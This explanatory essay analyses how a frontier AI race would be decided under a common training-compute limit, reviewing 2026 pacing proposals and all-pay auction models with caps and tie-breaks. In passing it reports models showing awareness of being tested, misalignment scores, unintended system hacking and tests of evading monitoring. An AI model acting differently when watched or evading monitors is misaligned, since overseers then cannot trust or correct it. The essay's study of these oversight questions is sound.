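# What decides a frontier AI race when every developer trains at the compute limit

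## The AI race, training compute and the limits now proposed

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Each tries to build stronger models than the others, and one of the main ways they compete is by using more computing power, or compute. In 2026, employees and executives of these companies, as well as outside researchers, began to propose ways to slow the competition. Some of the proposals would set a common limit for every developer, and the simplest to picture is a limit on the compute used to train a model. If every developer trains at that limit, none can win by using more training compute, so something else has to decide who comes out ahead.

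### Training compute and what it buys

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train one model. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Training compute measures total work, not speed, so doubling the number of chips can cut the time for a run by about half but doesn't change its FLOP count.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a very large body of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes this as training a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. In his view, most other techniques harness the intelligence this process produces. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier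 Models* puts the upper bound on what a model can learn from each token at about 16 bits, or about 11 once the model has learned how common each token is.

Developers judge pretraining by its loss, which says how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came in position i. A perfect predictor would score zero. Perplexity is the same quantity in another form, e to the power L, so "log-perplexity" and "pretraining loss" are two names for one number.

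Post-training comes after pretraining and consists mainly of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), lists solving science problems and writing code among the things models learn during post-training. Pretraining loss does not depend on any of this learning, which is important for the proposals below.

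More compute has meant more capability because it allows a larger model, more training text, or both. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that the logarithm of accuracy on popular benchmarks follows a simple power law in training compute: −log(accuracy) ≈ A / C^α, where C is the compute and A and α are constants for the task. This holds when the ratio of training tokens to model parameters stays fixed. Each doubling of compute multiplies −log(accuracy) by the same factor, 2^(−α), so gains continue but require more and more compute.

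Frontier models have also improved through better software, which lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from software. In April 2024, the best score on its capabilities index began rising nearly twice as fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove the cause, but it fits the view that post-training had become a large source of gains.

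### The race as an auction that everyone pays for

Economists often model contests of this kind as an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder takes the prize but everyone pays what they bid. Lobbying is a standard example, since a firm that loses the vote does not get its lobbyists' fees back. A training run is similar because a developer cannot recover the chip time and electricity it used, however its AI model ranks against the others. When an all-pay auction has a tight spending limit, the predicted result is that all the contestants bid exactly the limit and a random draw picks the winner. The random draw is a modelling convention that stands in for whatever would break the tie in reality.

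The fit is imperfect because a developer that comes second still has a model to sell, and investors seem to believe in more than one winner. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, September 2026) reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was seeking money at roughly $1.4 trillion. Such high valuations for both companies would make little sense if the loser got nothing. Still, developers spend the money before the result is known and nobody refunds it, which is what the argument requires.

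It also matters what the prize is. There are at least three candidates.

- **The best model.** The winner has the most capable model at a given date. This is harder to establish than it sounds. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, a score of about 154 on its index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so a lead of a point or two may be no lead at all. The answer can also change depending on whether one counts models that a developer uses internally and has not released.
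- **The first model.** The winner reaches some level of capability before anyone else, even if rivals match it months later. People who expect AI to automate AI research care most about this prize, because whoever gets there first could use the model to build the next one.
- **The largest market.** The winner has the most users or the most revenue. A slightly weaker model with better distribution can take this prize.

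One company could win all three, but a tie-break that settles one may be irrelevant to another. For instance, release dates show who was first but give little indication of whose model is best a year later.

### What is in force

As of early December 2026, no binding common limit on training compute is in force. The closest thing in American law is the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use to define a frontier model. A developer that exceeds it takes on safety duties but may still train as large a model as it likes. Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), but this would only bring more models under the same kind of duty.

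The most prominent agreement among the companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's new official term for AI. President Trump signed it on 29 September with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. It commits the companies to four layers of controls and audits, described in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to make sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that those controls work, an independent outside auditor checks them again, and a board committee oversees all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly on safety standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into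 law.

Those commitments don't cap compute, the size of a training run or pretraining loss. They aren't legally binding either. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). If anything, the administration favoured more compute. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump repeated his support for a rapid build-out of data centres on the same day, shortly after a poll in which 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks, according to Basu, treated the job as done.

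### The proposals of 2026

Most of these proposals use the word "pacing", which an open letter did much to popularize. In late July, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The letter did not specify exactly what to limit.

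The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals, tried to fill the gap within a week or so. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offered the government four options:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers;
- minimum allocations, for example 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and outputs the company publishes;
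- a rule that companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine;
- a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would judge.

With the example numbers, the minimum allocations would leave 5% of a company's compute for everything else, including training better models. None of the four sets a FLOP limit on a training run.

Amodei argued for slowing down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By mid-September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others had made commitments, which the Atlantic Council asked its experts to assess in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). In a sequel on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put the effort into alignment research and securing its model weights. He has also suggested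 that companies wait some days before using a newly trained internal model for capabilities research. The six-week delay binds only Anthropic, and it postpones the start of a training run without limiting its size.

On 18 November, Larsen and Dean (2026), also of the AI Futures Project, published the proposal closest to a compute limit, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They would cap the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. The company would log every job on its chips, classify each as capabilities work or not, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. Capabilities work covers experiments on algorithms and data, data generation and filtering, the training of stronger models, and any internal use of AI to support these. In their example disclosure, capabilities work takes 64% of the compute before the cap and serving customers takes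 19%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway progress as AI improves AI) by a year. They say they are not very confident in any given detail and acknowledge that their definition of capabilities work has many edge cases.

Four days later Pachocki proposed a different kind of limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements". He wants developers to adopt common limits and not to cross one until the ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. He expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI's unreleased November model was at 0.732. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) puts the recent decline at about 0.156 a year. At that rate, log-perplexity would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months.

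Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tied the idea to the standards that companies had promised to establish under the White House Accord. People outside OpenAI welcomed the data but were less enthusiastic about the limit. One problem is comparing different companies' models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token and would make them look closer to a fixed limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this isn't hard, which is probably right.

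Gaming is a harder problem to solve. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to any real text containing a Z. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. They also worry about overhang, because developers would keep discovering better algorithms that they are not yet allowed to use in pretraining, and would catch up very quickly once someone relaxed or broke the limit. They still support the proposal as a baseline to improve on.

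Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He praised loss as a research tool but named three drawbacks of using it as a limit, which 机器之心 reports at length. First, loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but a far higher capability score. Second, developers can easily make loss worse on purpose, because no customer pays for low loss. Third, a cap on pretraining alone would push developers towards smaller base models with very intensive reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. As evidence, he cites four Claude models that entered post-training together, whose misalignment scores fall from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. He rightly calls this evidence preliminary, because the largest model also showed the most awareness of being tested. He would keep loss as an early warning and add measures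 of general capability, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a record of how far AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, takes a further point from the reply, that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways of training.

### Three kinds of limit and what each leaves free

A recurring question in these arguments is what a developer can still do once it reaches the limit. The answer depends on which quantity is limited.

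| Limit on | What it restricts | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Each training run | FLOP that go into any one model | The split between pretraining and post-training; data; algorithms; the number of runs; experiments; staff; release date; compute for customers |
| All research compute | Experiments, data generation and training together | The split among those uses; ideas and staff; data from outside; release date; compute for customers |
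| Pretraining loss | How well the pretrained model predicts text | All post-training; total compute; experiments; new algorithms; release date; compute for customers |

A limit on each run is the closest match to the spending limit in the auction model, where every contestant faces the same fixed ceiling. But it has to be low enough to constrain developers. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. A limit at that level would barely have constrained Anthropic. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even with no restriction on the pace of its research. He adds that compute remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic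 data and reinforcement learning all use large amounts of it. So a per-run limit could tightly restrict the training of the final model while hardly slowing the research that improves the next one.

A cap on research compute also applies to that work. But the cap Larsen and Dean propose limits research to a share of each developer's compute, so it doesn't make developers equal. If one company has twice as many chips as another, 15% of its fleet is also twice as much compute, and it keeps its advantage. Only an absolute ceiling on research compute would remove that advantage.

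A loss limit holds every developer to the same loss but doesn't restrict the data, algorithms or compute used to reach it. A developer with better data or algorithms reaches that loss with less compute, and can use the saved compute for reinforcement learning or experiments.

Here, "the compute limit" means a ceiling on the total FLOP of each training run, including pretraining and post-training, unless another kind of limit is named. It is the same for every developer, every developer obeys it, and it is lower than what they would otherwise have used. Real limits would face cheating and developers who never signed up, but a race won by breaking the limit is an enforcement problem, and it is little help in understanding what decides the race among developers who comply.

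## Why contestants under a tight limit all spend up to it

The prediction that everyone bids exactly up to a tight limit comes from the economics of lobbying. Che and Gale (1998), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, found that a strict legal limit on how much each lobbyist may give a politician can raise total spending. They add that their auction model also suits research and development contests. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, later modelled an AI race as an all-pay contest.

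Two bidders compete for one prize. The bidder who values it at v₁ is called the stronger and the one who values it at v₂ the weaker, where v₁ > v₂ > 0. They bid at the same time and both pay their bids, so a bidder with value v who bids b gets v − b after a win and −b after a loss. Neither may bid more than the cap, m, and if they tie, each wins with probability one half. Both know the rules and each other's values. Che and Gale look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither bidder could do better by changing only its own.

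In an AI race, the bid is what a developer spends on training, and v is how much more first place is worth to it than second. The value of second place doesn't change the analysis, provided a developer would get that much whatever it spent.

### Without a limit

If v₁ = 10, v₂ = 6 and there is no cap, no pair of fixed bids is stable. If both bid 4, each would gain by bidding slightly more. They could keep outbidding each other until the bids reached 6, at which point the weaker bidder would rather bid nothing. The stronger bidder would then cut its bid to almost nothing, and the weaker would start bidding again. So in equilibrium, each bidder draws its bid at random from a probability distribution.

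Every bid that a bidder sometimes makes must give it the same expected payoff, or it would drop the worse ones. Write F₁(b) for the probability that the stronger bidder bids b or less, and F₂(b) for the same probability for the weaker. The weaker bidder never bids more than v₂, so the stronger could win for certain by bidding v₂ and keep v₁ − v₂. In equilibrium that is exactly its expected payoff, and the weaker bidder's is zero:

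v₂·F₁(b) − b = 0, so F₁(b) = b/v₂

v₁·F₂(b) − b = v₁ − v₂, so F₂(b) = 1 − v₂/v₁ + b/v₁

The stronger bidder therefore picks a bid at random between 0 and v₂, with every amount equally likely. The weaker bidder bids zero with probability 1 − v₂/v₁ and otherwise picks a bid the same way. When both bid above zero, each is equally likely to win, so the weaker bidder wins with probability v₂/(2v₁) overall. On average, the stronger bidder spends v₂/2 and the weaker spends (v₂/v₁)·(v₂/2), for a total of v₂(v₁ + v₂)/(2v₁).

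In the example, the weaker bidder stays out 40% of the time and wins 30% of the time. The stronger bidder spends 3 on average and the weaker 1.8, for a total of 4.8. The weaker bidder's reluctance, which economists call the discouragement effect, also lets the stronger bidder bid less.

### A loose limit

If the cap is now set at 4, between v₂/2 and v₂, bidding the cap becomes attractive because nobody can bid more. A bidder at the cap beats any lower bid and wins half the ties.

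This makes bids just below the cap pointless, since a small extra payment would win half of those ties. Both bidders therefore use bids from a lower range, up to some amount b′, or else bid m, and never bid anything in between. Since the lower bids and the cap must pay equally well, some algebra gives, for every bid b in the lower range,

v₁·[1 − F₂(b)] = v₂·[1 − F₁(b)] = 2m − b − b′

The two bidders can't both bid zero with positive probability, because either could then win for a trivial amount. The weaker one bids zero, again with probability 1 − v₂/v₁. Letting b approach zero in the equation then gives b′ = 2m − v₂.

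With m = 4, the lower range ends at 2. The stronger bidder bids the cap two-thirds of the time and picks from the lower range otherwise. The weaker bidder bids zero 40% of the time, picks from the lower range 20% of the time and bids the cap 40% of the time. They tie at the cap in about 27% of contests. The weaker bidder wins 30% of contests overall and total spending averages 4.8, the same as without the cap.

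This is why contestants all spend up to a limit only when it is tight. Under a looser limit, the contestant that values first place more would often spend the maximum, while the other would often not compete.

### A tight limit, and why the change is a jump

When the cap is below v₂/2, both bidders always bid the cap. Suppose m = 2.9. If the stronger bidder bids 2.9, the weaker can match it and expect a small gain of 6/2 − 2.9 = 0.1. Any lower bid is certain to lose, and a higher one is not allowed. The stronger bidder expects 10/2 − 2.9 = 2.1 and cannot do better by changing its bid.

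The only equilibrium is for both bidders to bid the cap. In any equilibrium with random bids, at least one bidder would earn zero on average, but here each can guarantee itself a positive average payoff by bidding the cap. So they always tie, the tie rule gives each a 50% chance of winning, and total spending is 2m, or 5.8. With a cap just below 3, total spending is almost 6.

| Cap | Weaker side wins | Total spending | Contests tied at the cap | Expected payoffs (stronger, weaker) |
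|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 4.8 | 0% | 4, 0 |
| 4 | 30% | 4.8 | 27% | 4, 0 |
| Just below 3 | 50% | almost 6 | 100% | about 2, about 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 4 | 100% | 3, 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 100% | 4, 2 |

The weaker bidder's chance of winning jumps from 30% to 50% when the cap falls below 3. At exactly 3, if the stronger bidder always bids the cap, the weaker expects 6/2 − 3 = 0 from matching it, the same as from staying out. Che and Gale find many equilibria here, in which the weaker bidder bids the cap with any probability from 60% to 100%. Its chance of winning then ranges from 30% to 50%, and expected total spending from 4.8 to 6. Only the low end of these ranges remains if the cap is slightly higher, and only the high end if it is slightly lower, so a small cut that takes the cap below 3 makes the weaker bidder always bid, when it had been staying out 40% of the time.

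Olszewski and Siegel (2016), in *Bid Caps in Contests*, attribute the jump to the difference between the bidders' opponents. The stronger bidder faces an opponent who often stays out, while the weaker bidder faces one who never does, so the weaker bidder's probability of staying out can shift all at once to bidding the cap. In contests with very many contestants and prizes, everyone faces nearly the same competition, so a small change in the cap has only a small effect. A race among a handful of frontier developers looks more like the small contest.

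People in a laboratory mostly behave as theory predicts. *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants* (Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech, 2022) reports an experiment in which 240 participants played repeated auctions in pairs under various rules. The prize was worth 180 units of play money to one side and 60 to the other. With a cap of 29, just under half the weaker side's value, the stronger side bid the cap 84.4% of the time. The weaker side bid the cap 67.9% of the time and nothing 21.9% of the time. Total spending was 45.4, almost the same as the 45.7 without an effective cap, although theory predicted a rise from 40 to 58.

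The zero bids are only weak evidence against the theory, because the cap was close to the threshold. A weaker player who matched an opponent at the cap could expect to gain only 60/2 − 29 = 1 unit. The experiment suggests that when a limit is barely tight enough in theory, some contestants will stay out in practice. A much tighter limit would give them a stronger reason to bid.

### What the coin flip costs

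In the uncapped example, the bidder who values the prize at 10 wins 70% of contests, so the prize is worth 8.8 on average to the winner. Under a tight cap, this average falls to 8. The 0.8 drop is the whole loss if the bids are simply transfers, as when a politician gets full value from a campaign contribution.

Training costs are different because a run uses up electricity and ties up chips, though some of the money is profit for chipmakers. In the extreme case where all the spending is waste, the two bidders' combined payoff measures the benefit to society. It is 4 without a cap, about 2 with a cap just below 3, and 4 again at a cap of 2. So a limit slightly below the threshold increases spending and makes the weaker bidder more likely to win, while a much tighter one saves enough to make up for choosing the winner by coin flip. The stronger bidder does better than in the uncapped contest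 only if the cap is below 1, whereas the weaker gains from any cap below 3. In an AI race, this would give the developer with the most to win a reason to resist moderately tight limits.

All of this assumes that the bidders' own values are the right measure, which Che and Gale question. Their example is a company lobbying against consumers, who each leave the effort to others and so bid less than the prize is worth to them as a group. A developer might value first place highly because customers would get more out of its models, because it expects to shut out rivals, or because it ignores risks that fall on other people. A random winner is a loss in the first case but might be an improvement in the other two.

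### More than two contestants

Without a cap, only the two contestants that value the prize most spend anything, however many others there are. A cap can bring in more of them. Number the contestants from highest value to lowest. Che and Gale show that there is an equilibrium in which the top k bid the cap and the rest bid zero if

vₖ/k > m > vₖ₊₁/(k + 1)

The k contestants at the cap each have a 1/k chance, so the cap must cost less than that chance is worth to them.

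Suppose the example has a third bidder with a value of 5, and the cap is 2.2. In one equilibrium, the bidders with values 10 and 6 bid the cap, and the third stays out because a one-in-three chance of winning is worth only 1.67 to it. In another, the third bids the cap and the second stays out, because the same chance is worth only 2 to the second. The theory doesn't determine which of them competes. All three bid the cap only when it falls below 1.67, and the strongest bidder's chance of winning is then one in three, compared with 70% without a cap.

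All n contestants spend up to the limit m only if m is below vₙ/n, where vₙ is the lowest value any of them places on winning. Each entrant makes this condition harder to meet, because a newcomer lowers the others' chances of winning and may value winning less than they do. A limit low enough for two developers to spend up to it might be too high for a fifth to do the same.

### Would a compute limit be tight?

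On cost alone, first place is probably valuable enough for every developer to train at the limit. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of individual training programmes at the 2026 frontier in the hundreds of millions of dollars and gives projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. If a run at the limit cost $3 billion and five developers competed, all five would train at the limit as long as first place was worth more than $15 billion to each of them. The companies' valuations make that plausible, although they cover far more than the lead in one round of models.

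However, if first place is worth $50 billion to the second-keenest developer, the uncapped theory predicts that the keenest will spend $25 billion on average, many times the cost of a frontier run. Perhaps first place is worth less than that because the lead lasts only a few months. Shortages of chips and power also hold developers back, and much of what they spend to win goes on experiments and data, which a limit on each run doesn't restrict.

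The limit would also be set in FLOP, while developers pay in dollars, and a developer with its own chips may pay less for the same run. *The tripartite auction folk theorem* (Levine, Mattozzi and Modica, 2024) extends the two-bidder result to such cases. Both bidders bid the cap if that costs each of them less than half of what the prize is worth to them, even when their costs differ and don't rise in proportion to the bid.

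### Which assumptions hold for AI

Che and Gale's finding that a cap can raise total spending is fairly robust to secrecy. They argue that it depends on the difference between the bidders, not on whether they know each other's exact values, and *Caps in asymmetric all-pay auctions with incomplete information* confirms that it can still hold when each bidder's value is private. Two developers can know little else about each other and still both spend up to the cap, if both are sure that the prize is worth more than twice the cost of the cap to each of them.

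It matters more that the bidders choose once, without watching each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing a technology until each decides to stop for good. Every advance raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where, with the firms level, the percentage gain in profit from advancing a little further no longer exceeds the disaster risk it adds. If that point came before the compute limit, no developer would reach the limit. But when firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there are also equilibria in which neither ever stops, and in those a limit would hold them back.

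The limit must also be rigid. In a two-bidder auction, a limit that both bidders can exceed at the same extra cost always lowers total spending, according to earlier work that Olszewski and Siegel review.

The weakest assumption is that the highest bid wins, which for AI means that capability depends only on training compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations, counts how many could still have been made under various compute caps, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. So developers held to the same compute would keep finding ways to get more out of it, and they might find different ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a developer with less compute to make up the difference: improving its algorithms and data faster than its rivals, copying their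 innovations, and training on the output of their models. Only the first could put it ahead. With equal compute, copying would tend to keep developers level, but a discovery that others can't copy quickly would put one of them ahead.

Che and Gale derive the bunching, but they assume, in a single bracketed sentence, that a fair coin toss breaks ties. In the uncapped auction the tie rule makes no difference, because ties almost never happen. *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions* (Szech, 2015) shows that once a cap binds, different tie rules produce different equilibria. Szech gives the example of the 1896 Olympics, where two weightlifters lifted the same top weight and a jury gave the title to the one with the better style. Nobody has written a tie rule for AI models, and users and rivals will judge whatever differences remain between models trained with the same compute.

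## How a small advantage, luck or another way to spend changes the result

Two AI models trained with the same compute will almost never be equally good, so no coin flip is needed to decide between developers at the limit. One developer may have a lasting edge, a model may turn out well or badly by luck, or a developer may spend money on something the limit doesn't restrict. Economists have added each of these to contest models, and each bidder's chance of winning is often far from 50%. The examples below keep the same two bidders, a stronger one who values first place at 10 and a weaker one who values it at 6.

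### Ties that favour one side

Szech keeps Che and Gale's auction but lets the tie rule favour either bidder. Write q for the weaker bidder's chance of winning a tie. If both bid the cap, m, the weaker expects q·v₂ − m and the stronger expects (1 − q)·v₁ − m. Both always bid the cap only if neither would lose money by it:

m ≤ q·v₂ and m ≤ (1 − q)·v₁

With a fair coin, this gives the familiar threshold of 3. The threshold is highest, at 3.75, when the weaker bidder wins 62.5% of ties. An organiser who wanted the two bidders to spend as much as possible would choose these two values, and the bidders would spend 7.5 in total.

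A tie-break rule that favours the stronger bidder lowers the threshold. If the weaker bidder wins 40% of ties, the threshold drops to 2.4, so under a cap of 2.9 it would lose 0.5 on average by always matching its opponent. By Szech's formulas, it instead bids nothing 57% of the time and the cap 34% of the time, while the stronger bidder bids the cap 86% of the time. The weaker bidder then wins only 17% of contests, compared with 50% under a fair coin. Under a cap of 2, both would still always bid the cap, and the weaker bidder would win 40% of contests. A slightly uneven tie-break therefore changes the result much more when the cap is close to the threshold than when it is very tight.

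If the stronger bidder wins every tie, the weaker one never bids the cap, however low it is, because matching the stronger bidder there loses and neither can bid more. With a cap of 2.9, the weaker bidder stays out with probability 1 − m/v₁, or 71%, and otherwise bids below the cap. It wins 7% of contests. Together the two spend about 2.6, down from 4.8 without a cap. Che and Gale's finding that a cap can raise spending therefore depends on how ties are broken.

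### A known head start

A head start adds a fixed amount to one side's score before anyone spends anything, so it matters at every bid, whereas a tie rule matters only when two bids are exactly equal. Pastine and Pastine (2009), in *Politician preferences, law-abiding lobbyists and caps on political contributions*, model a politician who prefers one lobbyist's policy, so the other lobbyist has to outspend the favourite by some margin to win. In an AI race, the head start might be better data or a training method that rivals can't copy, measured as the extra spending a rival would need to make up for it.

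Suppose the stronger bidder has a head start of h and also wins ties. The weaker then wins only by bidding more than h above it. Let r be the smaller of m and v₂, which is the most the weaker bidder would or could ever bid. The stronger can win for certain by bidding r − h, so its expected payoff is v₁ − r + h, and the weaker's is zero. As before, each bidder must earn the same from every bid it uses:

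v₂·F₁(b − h) − b = 0, for bids b between h and r

v₁·F₂(b + h) − b = v₁ − r + h, for bids b between 0 and r − h

From the first equation, a bid of b by the weaker bidder wins with probability b/v₂. From the second, the weaker bidder spreads its positive bids evenly between h and r, with density 1/v₁, and otherwise bids nothing. Its overall chance of winning is therefore

∫ (b/v₂)·(1/v₁) db, from h to r, which equals (r² − h²)/(2·v₁·v₂)

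Pastine and Pastine derive the same formula. When the stronger bidder has a head start of 0.5 and there is no cap, r is 6 and the weaker bidder wins 29.8% of the time, barely below the 30% it would win without the head start. With a cap of 2.9, it wins only 6.8% of the time, because it can no longer overcome the head start by bidding a little more once its opponent bids 2.4 or more.

The size of the head start makes little difference. If it were 0.01 instead of 0.5, the weaker bidder's chance of winning at a cap of 2.9 would be 7.0%. The result depends on both bidders knowing who would win if they spent the same amount.

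If the weaker bidder has the head start, the limit works the other way. Without a cap, the stronger bidder can outbid the head start and wins 70% of contests. Once the cap falls below 6.5, it can no longer be sure of doing so, and the weaker bidder's chance of winning jumps from 30% to 65%. At a cap of 2.9, that chance reaches 93%. A rigid limit therefore shifts the advantage from the bidder who most wants to win to the one who would be ahead at equal spending.

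Bidders in these contests don't cluster at the limit. When the stronger bidder is ahead by 0.5 and the cap is 2.9, the stronger bids 2.4 about half the time and never needs to bid more. The weaker stays out 76% of the time. Pastine and Pastine (2012), in *Incumbency advantage and political campaign spending limits*, warn that such a limit may look irrelevant because few candidates spend that much, even though it changes what both candidates do. Likewise, if a leading AI developer trains below a compute limit, the limit may be too high to matter, or it may be keeping rivals from catching up.

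These numbers aren't forecasts. A developer that is slightly behind would be unlikely to skip three out of four rounds, because it would then have nothing new to sell. But even if both developers trained at the limit, the race wouldn't be a coin flip, because a leader with a fixed and certain edge would win every time.

### An edge that grows with spending

Some advantages are not a fixed amount. A developer with better algorithms gets more from every FLOP, so its advantage grows with the size of the run. The 2012 model covers both kinds. An incumbent politician starts with a head start of h and gains e₁ in support from each unit of spending, while the challenger gains e₂. If both spend the limit, m, the challenger comes out ahead only when

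m·(e₂ − e₁) > h

Pastine and Pastine build on a 2008 model by Meirowitz, in which a spending limit helps a challenger who is worse at raising money, provided that voters break ties in the challenger's favour. They find that if the incumbent has any head start, a limit helps the incumbent unless the challenger gets more from each unit spent. This holds regardless of how good each candidate is at raising money.

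If the stronger bidder has a head start of 0.5 and the weaker gets 25% more from each unit it spends, they are exactly level at a limit of 2. The formulas in the 2012 paper give the weaker bidder a 37% chance of winning without a limit, 97% with a limit of 2.1 and 4% with a limit of 1.9. Real contests would not flip so abruptly, but higher limits still favour the developer that makes better use of compute, and lower ones favour the developer whose advantage doesn't depend on compute.

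Sorting AI advantages into those that grow with the size of a training run and those that don't is partly guesswork. Better pretraining algorithms probably help more in a larger run, while a private collection of examples from paying customers may add about the same amount at any size. If so, governments negotiating how high to set a common compute limit would also be choosing which of these two kinds of developer to favor, perhaps without meaning to.

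### What people did in the laboratory

The experiment by Llorente-Saguer and colleagues also tested uneven tie-breaks. Students at the University of Bonn each played 40 auctions against changing opponents, 20 in the stronger role and 20 in the weaker. The experimenters paid them for four of the auctions. Some groups played with the cap of 29, and others with a looser cap of 53 and one of three tie rules.

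A player's average payoff plus its average bid equals the prize (180 or 60) times its share of wins, so dividing that sum by the prize gives the share. The results below come from the second half of each role, after players had some practice.

| Cap | Weaker side's chance in a tie | Wins by weaker side, predicted | Wins by weaker side, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (too high to matter) | 50% | 17% | 22% |
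| 29 | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| 53 | 50% | 17% | 25% |
| 53 | 83% | 82% | 54% |
| 53 | 100% | 87% | 67% |

Letting the weaker side win every tie raised its share of auctions won from a quarter to two-thirds, with the cap still at 53. Theory predicted an even bigger increase. It also predicted that the stronger side would bid slightly more when the weaker side won five ties out of six, but the stronger side's average bid fell from 35.2 to 25.7. Both sides bid zero more often than predicted under this rule. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues think this fits players who reason only a step or two ahead about what their opponent will do.

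In the groups with a cap of 29, the stronger side won almost two-thirds of the time despite the fair coin, largely because the weaker side sometimes stayed out.

In *Contests with Incumbency Advantages*, Otsubo (2012) ran an experiment closer to a race with a known leader. The prize was worth the same to both sides, but one side, the incumbent, won every tie. The 256 participants played 60 rounds under a spending limit of either 8 or 13 tokens. With a prize of 15, the theory predicts that lowering the limit from 13 to 8 cuts the challenger's chance of winning from 40% to 16%. Incumbents won significantly more often under the lower limit. In one of the four versions, with a prize of 15 and a limit of 13, challengers bid nothing 38% of the time, compared with the predicted 20%.

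Students playing for a few euros responded to a known advantage under a limit roughly as the models predict, but they are a weak guide to companies that spend billions. Election results have not always matched the head-start models. Avis, Ferraz and colleagues found in *Money and Politics* that stricter spending limits made Brazilian mayors less likely to win re-election.

### When developers can spend on something else

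All of these limits are rigid, meaning that a bidder who reaches the cap can do nothing more to improve its chances. In practice, people often find another way to improve theirs. In a comment on Che and Gale's paper, the economists Todd Kaplan and David Wettstein (2006) give the example of the University of Oregon, which followed the strict rules on recruiting college athletes but spent $3 million on a football locker room.

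They assume that both bidders can exceed the cap, but only at a higher cost, such as a fine or the added expense of a less efficient substitute. They find that such a limit has no effect on who wins. The stronger bidder still wins 70% of contests, and the two still spend 4.8 in total, including fines and substitutes.

Suppose each bidder first decides how much to spend in total and then buys the highest score it can. Both face the same prices, so whoever spends more still gets the higher score. The limit changes how much score the money buys, but it doesn't change what either bidder gains by outspending the other. If every unit of score beyond 2.9 cost twice as much as before, the weaker bidder would still spend at most 6, which would now buy a score of 4.45 instead of 6. Both bidders' scores would fall, but their chances of winning wouldn't change.

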